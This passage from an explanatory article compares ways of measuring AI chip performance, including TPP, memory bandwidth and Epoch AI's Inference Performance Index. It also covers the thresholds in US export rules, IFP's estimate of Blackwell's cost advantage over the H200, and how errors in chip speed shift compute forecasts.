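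The unit also works well for training when compute and bandwidth rise together, as they did from the H100 to the GB200.

The main argument against the unit is that companies use their chips for much more than pretraining. In Dean's forecast, pretraining falls from 24% of the leading company's compute in 2024 to 1% at the end of 2027. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises to 19%, and generating synthetic data takes another 22%. Both require generating a lot of text, and this depends more on memory bandwidth than pretraining does.

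Dean considers TPP a strong proxy for inference (running a trained model) but uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. For this estimate, one H100-equivalent is 3.6 TB/s, halfway between two versions of the H100. The forecast assumes that 1 million H100-equivalents of compute go to running them in late 2027, on a hypothetical inference chip with 100 times the compute of an H100 and 200 times the bandwidth. That gives the company the bandwidth of 2 million H100s. GB300s with the same total TPP would provide the bandwidth of only about 0.6 million. The number of AI researchers the company could run therefore depends heavily on the chip.

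### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI published an alternative for inference on 9 November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. The resulting Inference Performance Index expresses a chip's modelled capacity as a multiple of the GB300's on a fixed workload, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). The GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on work by AI agents, although its peak 8-bit performance is only 2.5 times as high.

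Part of the difference comes from the size of the scale-up group. A GB300 in a 72-GPU rack has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server. That B300 still has about 13 times the modelled capacity of the H100, far more than the 2.4-fold difference in memory bandwidth.

Memory capacity probably explains much of the rest. Suppose a model's parameters take 500 GB. A server with eight H100s has 140 GB left for users' caches of earlier tokens, while a server with eight B300s has about 1,800 GB. The B300 server can handle many more users at once, so each read of the parameters is shared among more of them.

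The choice of index also changes the estimated growth rate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. At these rates, inference capacity grows tenfold in 18 months and compute in 29. A forecaster who used compute as a proxy for inference capacity would therefore predict the tenfold increase in capacity almost a year too late.

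A chip has no single inference speed, because serving more users at once raises total output but slows each user down. Nexithon Technologies cites a Vera Rubin test in which 1,536 simultaneous requests produced 48,929 tokens per second, or about 32 per user. With five requests, the total was 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user.

Nvidia claims that the GB200 is 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference, but IFP notes that the factor falls to 5 in Nvidia's own results when each user receives only 4 tokens per second. The 30-fold comparison also runs the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8. After adjusting for format, networking and price, IFP estimates that the GB200 has only 1.7 times the H200's performance per dollar.

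#### Would a similar index help for training?

Training speed is simpler to estimate than inference speed because only total throughput matters, not how long a user waits for each token. Estimates based on compute alone also have smaller errors for training, though these errors are not always negligible.

The error in counts of the world's chips will be large as Vera Rubin replaces the GB300. By 8-bit peak, a Vera Rubin counts as 3.5 times as many H100-equivalents as a GB300, but so far its pretraining speed is only 1.6 to 1.9 times as high. A training index would be useful because it would correct this error, although it would change the results much less than the inference index did.

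Such an index would need a fixed set of models and a fixed number of tokens per chip, but it could let engineers use any number format that reaches the same loss. MLPerf's DeepSeek-V3 test already fixes the model, the target and a minimum batch. But companies choose their own cluster sizes, and some chips, such as AMD's MI355X, have no result. A calculated index could cover every chip, but someone would have to estimate the shares of time spent on compute, memory and the network, which are the hardest part of the additive rule to get right.

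### Which specifications US export rules limit

Export rules use data-sheet figures to limit how useful an exported chip can be for AI. The thresholds below are widely quoted, but the Commerce Department revises them often, so assessing a particular sale requires checking the current regulation.

Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence if its compute, measured as TPP, was at least 4,800 and its interconnect bandwidth was at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. The A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and exactly 600 GB/s.

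Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the compute of the A100 and H100 but had NVLink bandwidth of only 400 GB/s. Under the additive rule in the worked example, the interconnect limit would have reduced Chinese developers' training speed by about a quarter, but DeepSeek designed its model and training software to avoid much of that loss.

In October 2023 Commerce dropped the interconnect threshold. The new rules covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, and limiting it prevents buyers from replacing one large chip with several small, equally advanced ones. A second tier with somewhat looser restrictions started at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

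#### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. Its TPP of about 2,370 and density of about 2.9 were both just below the second tier. The rules didn't limit memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100 has.

The H20's rank therefore depends on the metric. It is the weakest chip in the table above by compute, at 0.15 H100-equivalents, but it has 1.2 times the H100's memory bandwidth, which also puts it ahead of Huawei's 910C.

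Each ranking is right for a different workload. The additive rule estimates the H20's training speed at 0.23 to 0.30 times the H100's, depending on the shares. But in the earlier example of generating text with an 8-billion-parameter model, reading the parameters for each token takes 4.8 milliseconds on an H100 and 4.0 on an H20. One read can serve many users, so the H20's arithmetic speed becomes the limit as their number grows. Ignoring the users' caches, the H20 is faster than the H100 for up to about 44 simultaneous users, but takes 6.7 times as long with 295. The H20 compares better with the H100 in long conversations, because reading the caches takes a lot of memory bandwidth and little arithmetic.

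The choice of metric also changes estimates of how much computing power a country has. IFP estimates that companies had installed about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025. These are equivalent to about 220,000 H100s by FP8 compute, or about 1.7 million by memory bandwidth. Dean counts a chip as AI-relevant only if it has a TPP of at least 4,000 and a density of at least 4, which excludes the H20.

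US officials later added memory bandwidth to the rules. In April 2025 they required a licence for the H20 and, according to Nvidia, for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. In December 2025 the US government decided to allow sales of the H200 to China. A Commerce rule in January 2026 allowed case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s, while the B200 exceeds both.

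### Blackwell's 1.5-fold advantage over the H200

In December 2025, while the government was considering H200 sales, IFP estimated that clusters of Blackwell chips had a 1.5-fold cost advantage in training, meaning that a cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than a cluster of B300s with the same FP8 peak. The figure does not measure the relative speed of the chips.

The chips themselves differ more. IFP lists 36 petaFLOP/s in FP8 for a server with eight B300s and 16 for one with eight H200s, so matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers. IFP uses rental prices, $41.24 for the B300 server and $22.58 for the H200 server, as a guide to their relative cost. The H200 servers therefore cost 2.25 × 22.58 ÷ 41.24, or 1.23, times as much as the B300 server. IFP also assumes that networking costs rise in proportion to the number of chips. The table combines these assumptions with the servers'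 maximum power to reproduce the estimate.

| Part of the cost | B300 cluster | H200 cluster with the same FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 87% |
| Networking between servers | 19% | 43% |
| Energy | 10% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 145% |

The total is close to IFP's figure of 50%, and extra layers of switches in the larger cluster could explain the difference. More than half of the extra cost comes from networking, so the penalty would shrink noticeably if a developer could connect H200s more cheaply than IFP assumes.

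The right figure depends on what limits the buyer. For a Chinese company with a fixed budget and no limit on the number of chips, it is 1.5. For a licence that allows a fixed number of chips, the ratio of 2.25 is more relevant. By FP8 peak, 100,000 H200s are equivalent to about 44,000 B300s, but using 1.5 as the relative speed would give 67,000. For a data centre with a fixed power supply, the ratio happens to be about 1.5 again, because a B300 server draws 15.1 kilowatts and an H200 server draws 10.2.

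All of these ratios assume that both chips train in FP8 and achieve the same MFU. The H100 and the GB200 did have roughly the same MFU in BF16. IFP chose FP8 because no frontier developer was then known to exploit Blackwell's FP4 speed in training. If the B300 reached its full FP4 peak, it would provide about five times the H200's performance per dollar. Nvidia has since trained large models in FP4, but the measured gains are well below the nominal ones. If FP4 made B300 training 1.3 times as fast as FP8, for example, the B300's cost advantage would rise from 1.5 to about 1.9.

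IFP's national comparison also depends heavily on the number format. IFP estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the US would have 21 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China if Blackwell chips run in FP8, and 49 times as much if they run in FP4. An earlier IFP estimate based on TPP was 31 times.

### How much an error shifts a date

An error in a chip's speed changes the date at which a forecaster expects total computing capacity to reach some level. If capacity grows by a factor g per year and the estimate is wrong by a factor e, the date shifts by

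months = 12 × ln(e) ÷ ln(g)

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, estimates from quarterly compute sales that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 per year since 2022. At that rate, an error of 1.5 times shifts the date by about four months (12 × ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3.3). *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the growth factor, which puts the shift between three and a half and five months.

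Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare this with roughly 6 in 2023. The table shows how the slowdown depends on which quantity is measured.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Shift from a 1.5-fold error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute sold per quarter, since 2022 | 3.3 | 4 months |
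| Compute sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 5 months |
| World's stock of compute, Dean's forecast | 2.25 | 6 months |
| Leading company's compute, Dean's forecast | 3.4 | 4 months |
| Chip efficiency alone, Dean's forecast | 1.35 | 16 months |

The shifts in the first four rows are short because the number of chips is growing quickly, as well as their speed. For example, the total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so computing power per chip rose by a factor of only 1.2.

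An error in one new chip matters even less at first, because older chips make up most of the total. If a forecaster overestimates Vera Rubin's speed by 1.5 times, and the chip therefore appears to provide 40% of the world's capacity, the total is too high by about 15%. That shifts a forecast date by less than two months at a growth factor of 2.5 per year.

For forecasts several years ahead, the growth rate matters more. A tenfold increase takes 34 months at Dean's rate of 2.25x per year and 23 months at 3.3x. The number of chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that most companies don't disclose exact sales, so its figures are estimates, often with significant uncertainty.

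A 1.5-fold error matters much more when the number of chips can't grow. If a developer overestimates the speed of a fixed cluster by that much, a training run expected to take three months will take four and a half. If power or export limits hold the number of chips constant for years, only better chips can raise capacity, and the shift is closer to the 16 months in the last row.

An error in the estimated relative speed of chips also matters when two countries have nearly equal capacity. IFP estimates that unrestricted H200 exports could reduce the US advantage over China in compute produced in 2026 to as little as 1.2 times. If the H200 were 1.5 times as useful relative to Blackwell as IFP assumes, China could end up ahead. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. An error of 1.5 times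 in either direction would put it at 5% or 11%, still a small fraction of the American site's capacity.
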